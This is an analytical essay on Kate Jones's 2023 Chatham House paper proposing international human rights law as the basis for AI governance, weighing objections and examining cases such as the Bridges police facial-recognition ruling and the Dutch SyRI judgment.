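# Kate Jones's Chatham House case for human rights law as the basis of AI governance

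## The paper, its author and the law it relies on

Kate Jones's *AI governance and human rights* (2023) is a research paper on the rules that states and companies should follow when they build and use artificial intelligence. Jones, a lawyer and former UK diplomat, argues that the "baseline" for those rules should be international human rights law, which consists of the treaties, court rulings and UN guidance that set out what states owe to every person. She calls this law necessary but not sufficient. Governments may add new rights to it and companies may add ethical commitments, but neither should start from scratch. She objects that most of the people writing rules for AI, particularly in the UK and the US, had started from scratch, producing AI ethics principles (voluntary statements of the values AI should respect) and largely leaving out human rights law.

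### How the paper came about

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published Jones's paper on 10 January 2023, when she was an associate fellow of its International Law Programme. The Swiss foreign ministry paid for the series the paper belongs to. Jones drew on interviews and on two meetings in 2022, a Geneva roundtable in May and a London gathering that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-society group, convened in June. Chatham House takes no positions of its own, so the argument is Jones's alone. The paper is a legal and policy argument with no new data, and its figures come from other people's surveys.

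Jones came to the subject through diplomacy. She was legal adviser to the UK's mission to the United Nations in Geneva and then the UK's deputy representative at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, according to the International Institute of Communications' profile, *Kate Jones*. She later directed Oxford University's Diplomatic Studies Programme and sat on an AI ethics company's advisory board. In 2019 Chatham House published her paper on online disinformation, which applied human rights law to online political manipulation. The 2023 paper returns to it when discussing the rights to freedom of thought and opinion. These rights allow no exceptions, but their limits remain unclear because people took them for granted until technology created an industry of influence.

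On 2 May 2023 Jones became chief executive of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, or DRCF (*Kate Jones appointed CEO*, 2023). The forum brings together the four UK regulators responsible for competition, data protection, communications and financial services. She still held the post in November 2026, when Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*, described the forum as a voluntary body that makes no rules, takes no enforcement decisions and cannot direct its members. So the job puts Jones close to British AI regulation without giving her the power to carry out what her paper recommends. Her paper argues for basing AI governance on human rights law, but the phrase "human rights" does not appear in the DRCF's account (2026) of its March 2026 conference on responsible AI, which Jones opened. The account reports panellists' support for principles of trust, transparency, competition and consumer protection.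 This may reflect the remits of the four regulators more than any change in her views.

### Whom human rights law binds

The modern law of human rights dates from the years after the Second World War. In 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which lists rights such as free expression and education. The Declaration is not a treaty and does not by itself bind any state.

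Two treaties of 1966 turned most of the contents of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into legal obligations. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects liberties such as privacy, fair trial and peaceful assembly. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers health, education, work and social security. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. When Jones wrote, the United States had ratified only the first covenant and China only the second. Jones writes that every state is party to some of the core treaties and that a few of the treaties have almost every state as a member, which is a weaker claim than that every state has accepted every right.

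Enforcement differs too. Committees of experts oversee the two covenants by examining each state's record and publishing interpretations that carry weight, but the covenants have no court of their own. The European Convention on Human Rights, which dates from 1950, has the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The Convention binds the members of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union and includes the UK. A person who has failed in the national courts can take the state to the Strasbourg court, and the state must comply with the judgment. The EU also has its own Charter of Fundamental Rights, on which it built its data protection law.

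A few of the rights in these treaties, such as freedom from torture and freedom of thought, are absolute, meaning that a state may not limit them for any purpose. Most of the rights that matter for AI allow limits, on terms that the treaties set. Jones uses the example of peaceful assembly. The UN's Human Rights Committee, which oversees the civil and political covenant, first asks whether the state has interfered with the right. If so, it asks whether the interference had a basis in law, and whether it was necessary for and proportionate to one of the purposes that the covenant permits, such as public safety or the rights of others. The test of necessity and proportionality means that a state must need the limit for a legitimate aim, and that the limit must do no more harm than the aim justifies. Governments keep some discretion in how they put a right into practice. In Europe they have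 little discretion to ban protest outright and more to penalise protesters who deliberately disrupt ordinary life.

All these treaties bind states. Companies cannot join them, which matters a great deal for AI because companies build most of it. Two cases in the paper show the difference. In 2020 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop using SyRI, a program that searched the personal data of benefit claimants for signs of likely fraud. The court applied the European Convention directly and found that the law behind SyRI did not properly weigh the program's benefits against the intrusion into private life. Two years earlier a Finnish tribunal had ruled against a lender that refused a person credit based on statistics about other people, sorted by factors such as gender, first language, age and place of residence. The lender was bound by Finnish law against discrimination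 rather than by a treaty, though human rights treaties require states to have this kind of law.

Where national law has no relevant rules, only the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights remain. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in 2011. They are soft law, meaning agreed standards that guide conduct but are not enforceable in court by themselves. They have three parts.

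- States must protect people from abuse by companies, through "appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress" it. States already owe this duty under the treaties.
- Companies should respect human rights wherever they operate. They should adopt a public policy and carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, reducing, tracking and reporting the harm their work may do to people's rights. The principles apply to every business, though they expect more of large ones and of those whose work can do more damage.
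- Victims should have a remedy, which means redress for the person, accountability for those responsible and steps to prevent a repeat. Courts, regulators and companies' own complaints procedures can all provide one.

Under the Guiding Principles, states have a *duty* and companies have a *responsibility*, and a victim cannot sue a company under them. Jones keeps to this distinction in the body of the paper, where she calls states the primary bearers of duties. But her summary says that human rights law imposes "responsibilities on companies and organizations to comply", which a hurried reader could take to mean that such a suit is possible. A company that skips due diligence breaks no international law, though it may upset investors, and it may break national law in a country whose parliament has made due diligence compulsory. A few European states had done so by 2022, and the European Commission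 had proposed the same for larger companies across the EU.

### AI ethics principles in 2022

By the time Jones wrote, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, had listed more than 165 sets of AI ethics principles. Companies, governments, international bodies and campaign groups had written them. Themes such as data protection, transparency and the avoidance of bias recur, but the same words mean different things in different sets. A month later, in the Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* (2023), Jones wrote that, as a result, companies had difficulty working out what they should do and governments had difficulty working out how to regulate.

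Ethics principles and human rights law overlap. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI puts respect for human rights first among its values, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers does much the same in its standard for system design. The best count available to Jones came from Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who in 2020 reviewed 36 prominent sets of principles from around the world. They found that 23 referred to international human rights, but only five used human rights as the framework for the whole document.

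Jones misreports this finding slightly. She writes that many sets do not mention human rights at all and that, "of those that do", around 15 per cent take them as a framework. But five of the 23 sets that mention human rights do this, which is 22 per cent. Her figure fits five of all 36 sets, which is 14 per cent. The error makes the neglect look a little worse than it was, though only a small minority of sets built on human rights law by either measure. Nearly two-thirds at least mentioned human rights. Jones's word "overlooked" is therefore fair if it means that the law was seldom used, but too strong if it means that nobody had thought of it.

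Jones's other evidence supports the same conclusion, though some of it is weaker. A review of the national AI strategies that governments had published by January 2020 found that a majority referred to human rights, mostly in passing, and that all of those that did came from European states or India. Of more than 180 papers accepted for the 2022 meeting of a leading academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Jones found that three mentioned human rights in their abstracts. This is a crude measure, because a paper on racial bias in sentencing software is about the right to equality even if it doesn't use the term. Attendance at RightsCon, a large conference on technology and human rights, is better evidence. Human rights specialists discussed AI there, but only 11 per cent of those who came in 2022 worked in the private sector and 4 per cent in government, so few of the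 people who build or regulate AI were present.

Others had made the case before Jones. In 2019 Lorna McGregor, Daragh Murray and Vivian Ng proposed international human rights law as a framework for holding the users of algorithms to account, and Jones relies on them for the idea that this law can define the harm AI should avoid. In the same year Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna argued for designing and overseeing AI around human rights. They called AI ethics an "empty vessel" that anyone, including the technology industry, could fill with whatever they preferred. In 2020 Mark Latonero described the spread of AI principles as a crisis of legitimacy, and Jones cites him on the practical mechanisms that human rights law has and ethics lacks. Her contribution is more a synthesis than a new theory, addressed to officials and companies and followed by a long list of recommendations.

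### What the paper covers, and how it divides the subject

Jones concentrates on the EU, the UK and the US because, she says, most efforts to govern AI had come from developed states. She acknowledges that China is a leading developer and exporter of AI but does not describe how it regulates the technology. Her case for human rights law relies on its worldwide acceptance, which is in some tension with drawing her evidence about practice mainly from three jurisdictions. She treats one of these, the EU, as an exception to the general neglect of human rights.

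The paper appeared less than six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Jones mentions language models once, in a passage on software that detects or imitates human emotion, where she notes some researchers' concern about programs that mimic people. She mostly has in mind systems that score, sort or identify individuals: Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, face recognition in the street. Nothing in her argument excludes newer systems, because a right to privacy or to equal treatment does not depend on the type of software. She also asks for a clear division of responsibility between the developer of a system and a buyer who adapts it, but she does not work through how the law would apply to one general-purpose model that thousands of businesses use for different purposes.

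Jones divides AI governance into principles, processes and remedies. Principles are the standards that an AI system and the people behind it should meet. Processes are the steps that make sure they do, such as regulation, audits and algorithmic impact assessments, which review an automated system's likely effects, usually before anyone uses it. Remedies are what follows a breach of the standards.

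One of Jones's examples shows how principles, processes and remedies fit together. In 2020 Austria's public employment service began sorting jobseekers by their chances of finding work, using an algorithm that critics accused of discriminating by gender and disability. The principle here is the right to equal treatment. A sound process would have included testing the algorithm for such bias both before and after the service adopted it. A remedy would let a jobseeker find out how the algorithm had classed her and contest the result, and would require the service to correct the algorithm or stop using it. Most writers of AI ethics principles had worked on the standards, and a growing number of bodies were designing assessments and audits, but remedies had received the least attention. Jones found that many sets of principles include no remedies. Where their writers promise "accountability",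 they often mean an audit or some form of oversight, which may not help the person the system has harmed.

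## The argument for human rights law over ethics principles, and the objections

Jones does not lay out her case as a formal argument, but it reduces to three premises.

1. AI ethics principles are numerous and inconsistent, and nobody enforces them.
2. International human rights law already turns shared values into norms. The norms are relatively clear, most states have accepted many of them, judges can adapt them to new situations, and courts and monitoring bodies stand behind them.
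3. States are unlikely to agree on new global norms for AI in the present state of world politics.

Jones concludes that AI governance should start from existing human rights law, and that states and companies should add to it where it falls short. She concedes that the human rights system "is not perfect, and was not created with AI in mind", but argues that it is a better starting point than ethics principles. To refute her, a critic has to show that the law has a fault that ethics principles do not share, or that it lacks an advantage she claims for it.

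### The trouble with relying on ethics

Jones points out that ethics comes in many versions. She quotes Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty: "as long as you are focused on ethics, it's mine against yours." Some ethical principles, such as "beneficence", are too abstract to apply. Others mean whatever the people who wrote them decide, so a company can write its own definition of fairness and then announce that it has met it.

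Critics call this ethics-washing, which means using the language of ethics to protect a reputation without changing conduct. *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (Anna Su, 2022) gives the example of Google, which released its AI principles in June 2018 after a public backlash against its work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department project to analyse drone imagery. Many people accused the company of publishing the principles only because of the backlash. The timing does not prove bad faith, since a company may learn from a scandal. But outsiders could not hold Google to the principles, so they had little way to tell whether its conduct had really changed.

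Ethics may also do harm when it replaces law. CircleID's *What would a human rights based approach to AI governance look like* (2023) warns that a separate ethical framework can make existing human rights law seem inadequate, and so encourage standards that lack consensus or even contradict that law. Jones similarly worries that conflicting norms leave companies unsure what they must do.

Jones compares today's enthusiasm for AI ethics with the enthusiasm for human rights in the 1940s. People then supported the idea without agreeing on what it meant, and it took worldwide consultation and years of bargaining to produce the Universal Declaration and the two covenants. She sees no evidence that agreement on AI ethics would come more easily. The comparison also helps her opponents a little, because it shows that governments can turn vague principles into law. Her case against repeating that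 process for AI therefore depends heavily on her pessimism about world politics.

### Why the rule-writers passed over human rights

Jones's first explanation is that human rights specialists were absent from the discussions. She notes that human rights hardly appear in the abstracts from the 2022 fairness conference, that companies seldom mention them when advertising for AI ethics specialists, and that governments may consult human rights lawyers late or never.

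Jones also blames nine "myths" for the neglect of human rights in AI governance. Three concern the cost to business: that human rights block innovation, that companies need expensive lawyers to follow them, and that paying attention to them invites lawsuits. Jones replies that most innovators want common minimum standards, so that unscrupulous rivals cannot undercut them. She adds that ethical advice costs money too, and that a company's liability depends on the law, whether or not the company has thought about rights. Two more myths are that human rights bind only governments and that they stop at national borders. Here she relies on the UN Guiding Principles, which cover companies wherever they operate. Another three are that human rights are radical, that they are vague, and that they protect the wrong things. The last is that ethics holds all the answers.

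"Myth" is too strong a word for some of the nine beliefs. The treaties bind only states, and Jones herself writes that states owe their duties mainly to people within their own territory or jurisdiction, so both beliefs about reach are largely true of the binding law. She also gives no evidence of how many developers or officials hold any of the nine.

Su attributes the same neglect to attitudes towards regulation. Many technology companies, most of them American, think self-regulation is the best approach to AI, and people in both industry and government believe that law adapts slowly and stifles innovation. A company with these views could prefer ethics even if it understood human rights law perfectly well. Jones comes close to this explanation when she writes that a focus on ethics may reduce the appetite for regulation. Her Carnegie Council article adds a political cause, which is that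 parts of the media in the UK and some other European countries attack human rights for limiting the deportation of asylum seekers. If interests and politics explain much of the neglect, teaching human rights to computer scientists, as Jones recommends, will only partly fix it.

### Conflicts of values

The philosopher Cansu Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, objected to the proposal to "just replace 'ethics' with 'human rights'" and use the Universal Declaration as the set of rules, on the grounds that an action can be wrong even if it violates nobody's human rights. Stephen Downes, who summarised her essay on his website, gives the example of lying, which can be wrong even though people have no human right to hear the truth.

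This does little to weaken Jones's case, because she agrees that neither discipline can replace the other and wants the law only as a baseline. One of her own examples supports Canca. A travel insurer that doubled its prices for customers who had opted out of marketing emails would be treating them unfairly, but it would not be discriminating on any ground that the law protects, such as race or sex.

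Canca's other objection, as Jones reports it, is that human rights offer no guidance when values conflict. Jones calls this "largely unfounded" because courts weigh competing rights and interests by the settled test of necessity and proportionality, and have decades of judgments to draw on. In the Carnegie Council article, she gives the example of AI ethicists who debate when fairness means treating people alike and when it means treating them differently, overlooking 70 years of court decisions on the question.

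Fairness is a good test of her reply. Su cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's finding that fairness has at least 21 definitions, some of which conflict mathematically. Suppose a program predicts which defendants will reoffend, and 50 of every 100 people in group A and 20 of every 100 in group B will do so. In each group, the program flags 60 per cent of the future reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend. The program is equally accurate for both groups by these two measures, but it wrongly flags 40 per cent of the people in group A who won't reoffend, compared with 10 per cent in group B.

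| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged wrongly | 20 | 8 |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The program looks fair by one measure, because a flag is equally reliable in both groups, but unfair by another, because a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes mistakes, its designers cannot equalise the false alarm rates without creating an inequality somewhere else. The dispute over COMPAS, a risk-scoring program used in American courts, was partly about this trade-off. Jones cites the 2016 finding that COMPAS often overstated the risk from black defendants and understated the risk from white ones.

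Human rights law addresses such cases by prohibiting indirect discrimination, which means treating everyone the same in a way that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without an objective justification. If group A were an ethnic minority, a court could require the authorities to justify the gap between 40 and 10 per cent. That is more than most ethics principles provide. But no treaty specifies whether the flags' equal reliability would justify the gap, and judges would have to decide how much a false alarm matters compared with a missed offender. Jones accepts that courts may need to pay more attention to statistics and adopt standard thresholds where they can, but choosing a threshold is an ethical judgement.

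So Canca is right that the weighing needs ethics, and Jones's best answer is that under human rights law a judge does it. A judge hears both sides, gives public reasons and can bind the loser, and a higher court can correct the result. A company that applies its own principles doesn't have to provide any of these safeguards.

Absolute rights allow no limits, so weighing does not help with them, and everything depends on what counts as an interference. Jones discusses AI that reads or imitates emotion, including billboards that change their advertisements according to the reactions of passers-by. Such a billboard may collect no personal data, so privacy law may not cover it, though the right to freedom of thought might. But she admits that nobody has settled where acceptable influence becomes manipulation, and she asks legislators and courts to work it out, which leaves the law on this kind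 of AI hardly clearer than the ethics principles she criticises.

Jones's evidence that judges can adapt the law is sound, but it also shows how long they take. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights set new tests for the bulk interception of online communications and found that the UK's system had lacked adequate safeguards. Campaigners had filed the case in 2013, and the system was no longer in force by the time of the judgment. Jones acknowledges that the law develops slowly while technology moves quickly, which is one of her reasons for calling human rights necessary but not sufficient.

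### Individuals and groups

Critics commonly call human rights too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract to be a basis for governing AI, according to the abstract of a paper by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha that The Living Library reproduces. Smuha argues against all four criticisms and asks governments to go beyond general calls for human rights and build the institutions needed to apply them.

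The charge of Western bias applies to ethics principles at least as much as to human rights law. Su cites a survey of AI ethics guidelines that found African and Latin American countries unrepresented among their authors. Human rights, by contrast, have been adapted to local conditions by courts and campaigners in many countries. The complaint that human rights law is too abstract is fair if one reads only the text of a treaty, but weaker if one also considers the case law. Su still thinks that lawyers have to translate the general norms into specific rules for each technology.

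The objection about individualism is harder to answer. Su argues that a lawsuit over one person's right can distract attention from the system that produced the harm. A claimant who wins back a welfare payment that an algorithm wrongly stopped has not challenged the decision to automate welfare. She also cites studies showing that court cases over social rights in poorer countries have tended to benefit the middle and upper classes more than the poor. But a single case can end a harmful practice. A federal court stopped Arkansas from using an algorithm that had cut the nursing care of severely disabled people, leaving some alone for hours without food or a toilet. Rulings can also address harm to a whole population, as in 2021, when Canadian privacy regulators ruled that the face-recognition company Clearview AI had carried out mass surveillance of Canadians.

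Alessandro Mantelero, a scholar of data protection law, proposed in 2016 that this law should protect groups as well as individuals. His reason, which applies to most of the systems Jones discusses, is that software that sorts people treats each person as a member of a group they may not know exists. Jones replies that the rights to privacy, equal treatment and fair procedure already protect people whom AI has grouped together. She thinks it would be "a rash move" to add a new legal construct to decades of case law, and she worries that group rights could displace individual ones. When discussing remedies, however, she writes that complaint systems built for individuals deal badly with harms to many people, and she asks for group or representative complaints against a whole system.

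A group complaint procedure is enough for many cases. The Dutch court that stopped SyRI, the welfare-fraud program, found it discriminatory because the government used it only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, where address was a proxy for poverty and immigrant background. Existing rights covered this harm because the group matched categories that the law protects. But a group complaint still has to allege that someone has breached a right. The customers who opted out of marketing emails are a group only in the insurer's software, and letting them complain together would not give them a right that they could say was breached. Mantelero's proposal is strongest for groups of that kind, and Jones's reply does not cover them.

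### How much states agree on

Jones's second premise relies on worldwide acceptance of human rights, and her third on the difficulty of agreeing on anything new. Both need qualifying.

She notes that some governments' stated commitment to universal rights is waning, and cites a 2022 Chinese position paper. Yet Su reports that China's first national statement on AI ethics names respect for human rights as a fundamental norm. Practice Source's *AI regulation and human rights* describes Chinese regulation as in continuing tension with human rights, and perhaps incompatible with them, because the people who make it have stayed loyal to the principle of party rule. China's data protection statute nevertheless resembles the EU's on paper. The same words thus mean different things in different places, which is Jones's own complaint about AI ethics. Treaties and case law narrow the range of meanings,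 but only for states that have ratified the treaties and take the rulings seriously. Perry, Adan and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Digital Rights in 2025*, likewise find that the priorities of China, the United States and Europe have diverged, though they also see human rights norms evolving more broadly.

Jones's premise about new norms was too pessimistic if it meant that states would agree on nothing. UNESCO's members had adopted their recommendation on AI ethics some fourteen months before she published. Since her paper appeared, the Council of Europe has produced a treaty on AI, and the UN General Assembly has passed two resolutions by consensus. But these texts are based on human rights, as her conclusion recommends, and the UNESCO recommendation and the UN resolutions are not binding.

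Negotiators also made concessions to reach agreement. The campaign group Access Now argues that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty contain so many exceptions that they "make a mockery" of any claim to be based on rights. If that is right, a government can use the language of human rights as a company uses the language of ethics, to win approval for rules that leave it free to do what it wants.

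### Compliance on paper

Su makes a similar charge about companies. Organisations that monitor human rights rely on indicators, audits and impact assessments, and a company can learn to satisfy the auditor without changing what it does. In one of her examples, an outside auditor assessed the Bisha mine in Eritrea in 2015 and called the risk of child labour there "remote". The mine belonged to a Canadian company with a human rights policy based on the Guiding Principles. In 2020 Canada's Supreme Court allowed Eritrean workers who alleged torture to sue the company in Canada.

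Su's other example is Facebook, which commissioned an assessment of its operations in Myanmar after UN investigators found that it had played a "determining role" in stirring up hatred against the Rohingya minority. According to Su, the assessors concluded that the company had not caused or contributed to any harm to human rights. Mark Latonero and Aaina Agarwal later found that the assessment had not adequately examined the most serious effects. Su concludes that relying on human rights law can sometimes be about as weak as relying on a company's own ethics code.

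Two cases cannot show how often this happens, and the mining case also supports Jones's argument, because a court gave the workers the hearing that the audit could not. Jones herself warns that assessments can lend algorithms "a veneer of legitimacy", and she wants companies to publish the results and keep checking systems once they are in use. Su still thinks human rights law is better than corporate ethics, but asks for "tempered expectations".

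### The return of the voluntary approach

The strongest objection to Jones's case comes from her own view of voluntary rules. She writes that a purely voluntary approach is unlikely to protect people, because ethical commitments are ambiguous and commercial pressure is strong. But the UN Guiding Principles are soft law. Where no national statute applies, a company risks little more by ignoring them than by ignoring its own ethics code, so her complaint about the lack of enforcement applies to both.

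The Guiding Principles still differ from a company's ethics code in that the company cannot rewrite them and its competitors have the same responsibilities. They are also stricter. Human rights due diligence requires a company to reduce the risks it finds, whereas Google's principles at the time allowed it to proceed with a technology that posed a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

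The more important difference is that states have a binding duty to protect people from companies. Jones infers that governments must not simply wait to see how AI develops, and she calls on them to regulate it urgently. She also cites a 2022 article by José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Ramona Vijeyarasa on whether states must now pass binding rules.

This answer changes the argument, however, because the statute is then what protects a jobseeker from a company's biased software, and a parliament could just as well write an ethical principle into a statute. All voluntary rules lack enforcement, so that fault cannot by itself show that human rights are a better basis than ethics. Human rights law adds an existing obligation on states to legislate and a body of judgments for interpreting the laws they pass. This is a real advantage, but it does little for people whose government ignores the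 obligation.

Some writers on AI governance would therefore extend human rights obligations to companies directly. This would help most where the state is unwilling to act or is the company's customer. Su's example is SenseNets, a Chinese firm whose face-recognition technology the authorities used to monitor the Uyghur minority. She finds no clear legal remedy in that case beyond public pressure.

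Direct obligations on companies would probably require a new treaty, the kind of agreement Jones thinks unlikely. Negotiations on a binding instrument for multinational companies were still going on when Su wrote. The balancing test would also need to be adapted. A state justifies a limit on a right by pointing to a public purpose such as safety, and it is unclear which of a company's purposes should count, or whether profit should. Jones's approach, which works through national law, avoids these problems but depends entirely on governments.

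### Catastrophic risk

Jones says very little about whether AI could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. The only extreme case she names is military weapons, which threaten the right to life. Su also sets the subject aside, reasoning that general-purpose AI was "still very much in the far future", an assumption that is much less plausible now.

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2023), Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky propose negative rights as the foundation for international regulation and for technical constraints on future AI systems. A negative right forbids others to do something to a person, such as killing or torturing them, while a positive right entitles the person to something, such as schooling. They want principles general enough to guide a system in situations its designers did not foresee, but specific enough for engineers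 to implement. The problem of conflicting values is harder here, because an engineer would have to specify in advance what counts as causing a death, with no judge to settle doubtful cases before the system acts.

Human rights law can cover catastrophic risk through the state's duty to protect life, which gives governments a reason to act before anyone has died. Jones treats remedies as one of the law's main advantages over ethics, but they would be of little use after a catastrophe, so the law would have to rely almost entirely on prevention. Proportionality also works best when a court can see both the interference with a right and the benefit. Judges would find it much harder to decide how far a government may restrict AI development to avert a disaster whose probability experts dispute.

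## How human rights law judges an AI system: police facial recognition

A dispute over police cameras in Cardiff shows how the test of necessity and proportionality applies to an AI system. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with photographs of people the police are looking for. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner backed by the group Liberty, had lost in the Divisional Court in 2019. He won his appeal, which Tomlinson (2020) called the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

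South Wales Police used NEC's NeoFace Watch software. For each deployment, the force drew up a watchlist, mainly from its custody photographs. The software converted every face on the watchlist and every face the camera caught into a set of measurements, then scored how similar each captured face was to each one on the list. If a score passed a set threshold, an officer compared the two pictures and decided whether to alert colleagues nearby. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but produces more false alarms. The system deleted the facial data of unmatched people almost at once. Over about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018, it may have scanned 500,000 faces, most of them belonging to people of no interest to the police.

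Bridges complained about two deployments in particular. In December 2017 a police van scanned people in a busy shopping street for eight hours, using watchlists that included everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The software flagged ten people, eight of them correctly, and the police arrested two. The following March, the police pointed cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition while Bridges was protesting outside. The only match was a woman who had made a false bomb report the year before, and officers took no further action.

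### Interference and legal basis

Judges first ask whether the state has interfered with a right, here the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention. The police could not check whether the cameras had caught Bridges, but accepted his word that they had. The Divisional Court held that capturing someone's facial measurements interferes with private life, even if the computer keeps them only for a moment and anyone in the street can see the face. The appeal did not concern this finding.

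An interference must also have a basis in law, and the rules must be public and clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use their powers. Both sides agreed that the police had the power to use the cameras, but they disagreed about whether the rules controlled this power tightly enough. The Court of Appeal accepted that a more intrusive measure needs more precise rules. It placed facial recognition somewhere between two earlier cases, one about storing the DNA and fingerprints of unconvicted people and the other about police notes on a peace campaigner's attendance at protests.

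The rules consisted of the Data Protection Act, a government code on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies. The judges found that these left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One watchlist category, people about whom the police wanted intelligence, could cover anybody. The force had written only that it had tried the technology at all types of event, which set no limit on where it could use the cameras. Their use was therefore not "in accordance with the law" and breached Article 8.

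### Aim, necessity and balance

That finding settled the Article 8 claim. The judges considered proportionality anyway because they had heard full argument on it, but their view carries less weight as a precedent because the result did not depend on it. British courts divide the proportionality test into four questions.

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
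3. Could the authorities have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Considering all this and how severe the effects are, does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

Bridges's lawyers did not dispute that the police had an important enough aim or that the cameras served it, and on appeal they did not argue that a less intrusive method would have worked. The appeal judges therefore did not have to decide whether the police needed the cameras. They considered only whether the police had struck a fair balance, and agreed with the Divisional Court that they had. The force had used the cameras openly, for a limited time and to look for particular people, and the effect on Bridges was negligible.

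Bridges's lawyers replied that the court should count the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges disagreed, saying that a slight impact "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected". They accepted that if a claimant challenges a general policy or a statute, it may be right to weigh the effect on everyone it covers, but Bridges had complained about what the police did to him on two days.

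The judges seem to have replied too quickly, because some harms exist only at scale. An officer who recognises one face in a crowd does not change public life, but people may stay away from protests if they expect a camera to check every face there. Examining the effect on a single passer-by, or adding up many such effects, would not reveal that harm. A claimant would naturally raise it under the rights to free expression and assembly, but Bridges had dropped that part of his claim.

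### Bias and commercial secrecy

Bridges alleged that the police had never properly checked the software for bias, not that it was biased. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. This Public Sector Equality Duty governs how a body reaches its decisions, not their outcome.

A police officer had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no sign of bias. The software had been wrong in 208 of them, and 98.5 per cent of those false alerts concerned white people, about the same share as among the correct ones. The judges held that this was not enough, because nobody knew the racial make-up of the crowds. If 99.5 per cent of the people scanned were white, a non-white person was about three times as likely as a white person to be wrongly flagged. If 97 per cent were white, a non-white person was only about half as likely. The police could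 not find out which figure was closer, because they had deleted the data of unmatched people. This privacy safeguard prevented them from measuring bias in the street, so somebody had to test the software itself.

NEC refused, for commercial reasons, to release details of the faces it had used to train the software. An NEC manager told the court that the faces included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that the police could not assess the software for bias without the details. The Court of Appeal called NEC's secrecy understandable, but held that it did not excuse the police, who cannot delegate their equality duty to a supplier. The court also held that having an officer check each match was not enough, because people misidentify faces too. It therefore found that the force had breached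 its duty, although nobody had shown that the software was biased.

Jones reports that the ruling temporarily halted the force's use of the technology, and that the force later resumed using it for certain purposes. In her terms, the police had skipped a process they owed the public, and the remedy was mainly to prevent a repeat.

Jones's summary of the case is mostly accurate but overstates the ruling on data protection. She writes that the use of the cameras breached the Data Protection Act because it lacked a proper legal basis. The judges found a breach only in the force's data protection impact assessment, which had wrongly assumed that the cameras complied with Article 8. They rejected a complaint about another policy document and declined to consider the Information Commissioner's broader argument that the processing itself had no adequate basis in law. Jones also omits that the judges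 had no need to rule on proportionality, which makes the ruling look like a stronger endorsement of the cameras than it was.

The finding on bias rests on a British statute, and several of Jones's other cases also relied on national law. In Houston, teachers challenged an algorithm that rated their performance and could lead to their dismissal. A federal court let the claim proceed under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The school district then settled and dropped the system. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also considered due process when it allowed judges to consult COMPAS, the risk-scoring program, as long as the score does not determine the sentence. Jones fairly describes her list as covering human rights law "or its local equivalent", but these American cases are better evidence that judges can deal with AI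 than that they need international law to do so.

### A system that failed the balance

The Dutch ruling on SyRI, the welfare-fraud program, rested on the European Convention on Human Rights. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, the court accepted that detecting fraud was a "pressing social need", but held that a government introducing new technology has a special responsibility to balance such aims against private life. IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* lists SyRI's opacity and the amount of data it collected among the main reasons it failed.

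The facts account for much of the difference from Bridges. The Welsh police put up notices near their cameras and deleted most of the data immediately, while the Dutch government stored risk scores and refused to reveal how SyRI produced them. The form of the claim probably mattered too. A coalition had challenged the SyRI legislation as a whole, so the judges could consider everyone the law affected.

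Jones writes that the court also found SyRI discriminatory, which is probably too strong. Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* mentions only a "substantial risk" of discrimination, and The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) announces a breach of Article 8, on private life.

### What the seller should do

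The equality duty bound the police but not NEC. A company that sells facial recognition does, however, have responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles, including human rights due diligence. Jones says that due diligence for AI must involve the people the system may affect and continue after the system is in use. A seller would have to measure how often its software misidentifies people of each sex and ethnicity, and publish the results. It would also have to find out what each police force wanted the software for, and refuse or restrict a sale if the risk to people's rights was too great. People the software had wrongly flagged would need a way to complain.

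Jones gives two reasons why due diligence is especially hard for AI. The first is that a system may keep learning, which makes its effects hard to predict. This hardly applied to NeoFace, because NEC trained it only in laboratories and released a new version about once a year, which could have been tested before the police used it. The second is that a system's effects depend on where and how people use it. This applied fully, because a police force can use the same program to look for a missing child or to identify protesters, and it can change the threshold for a match.

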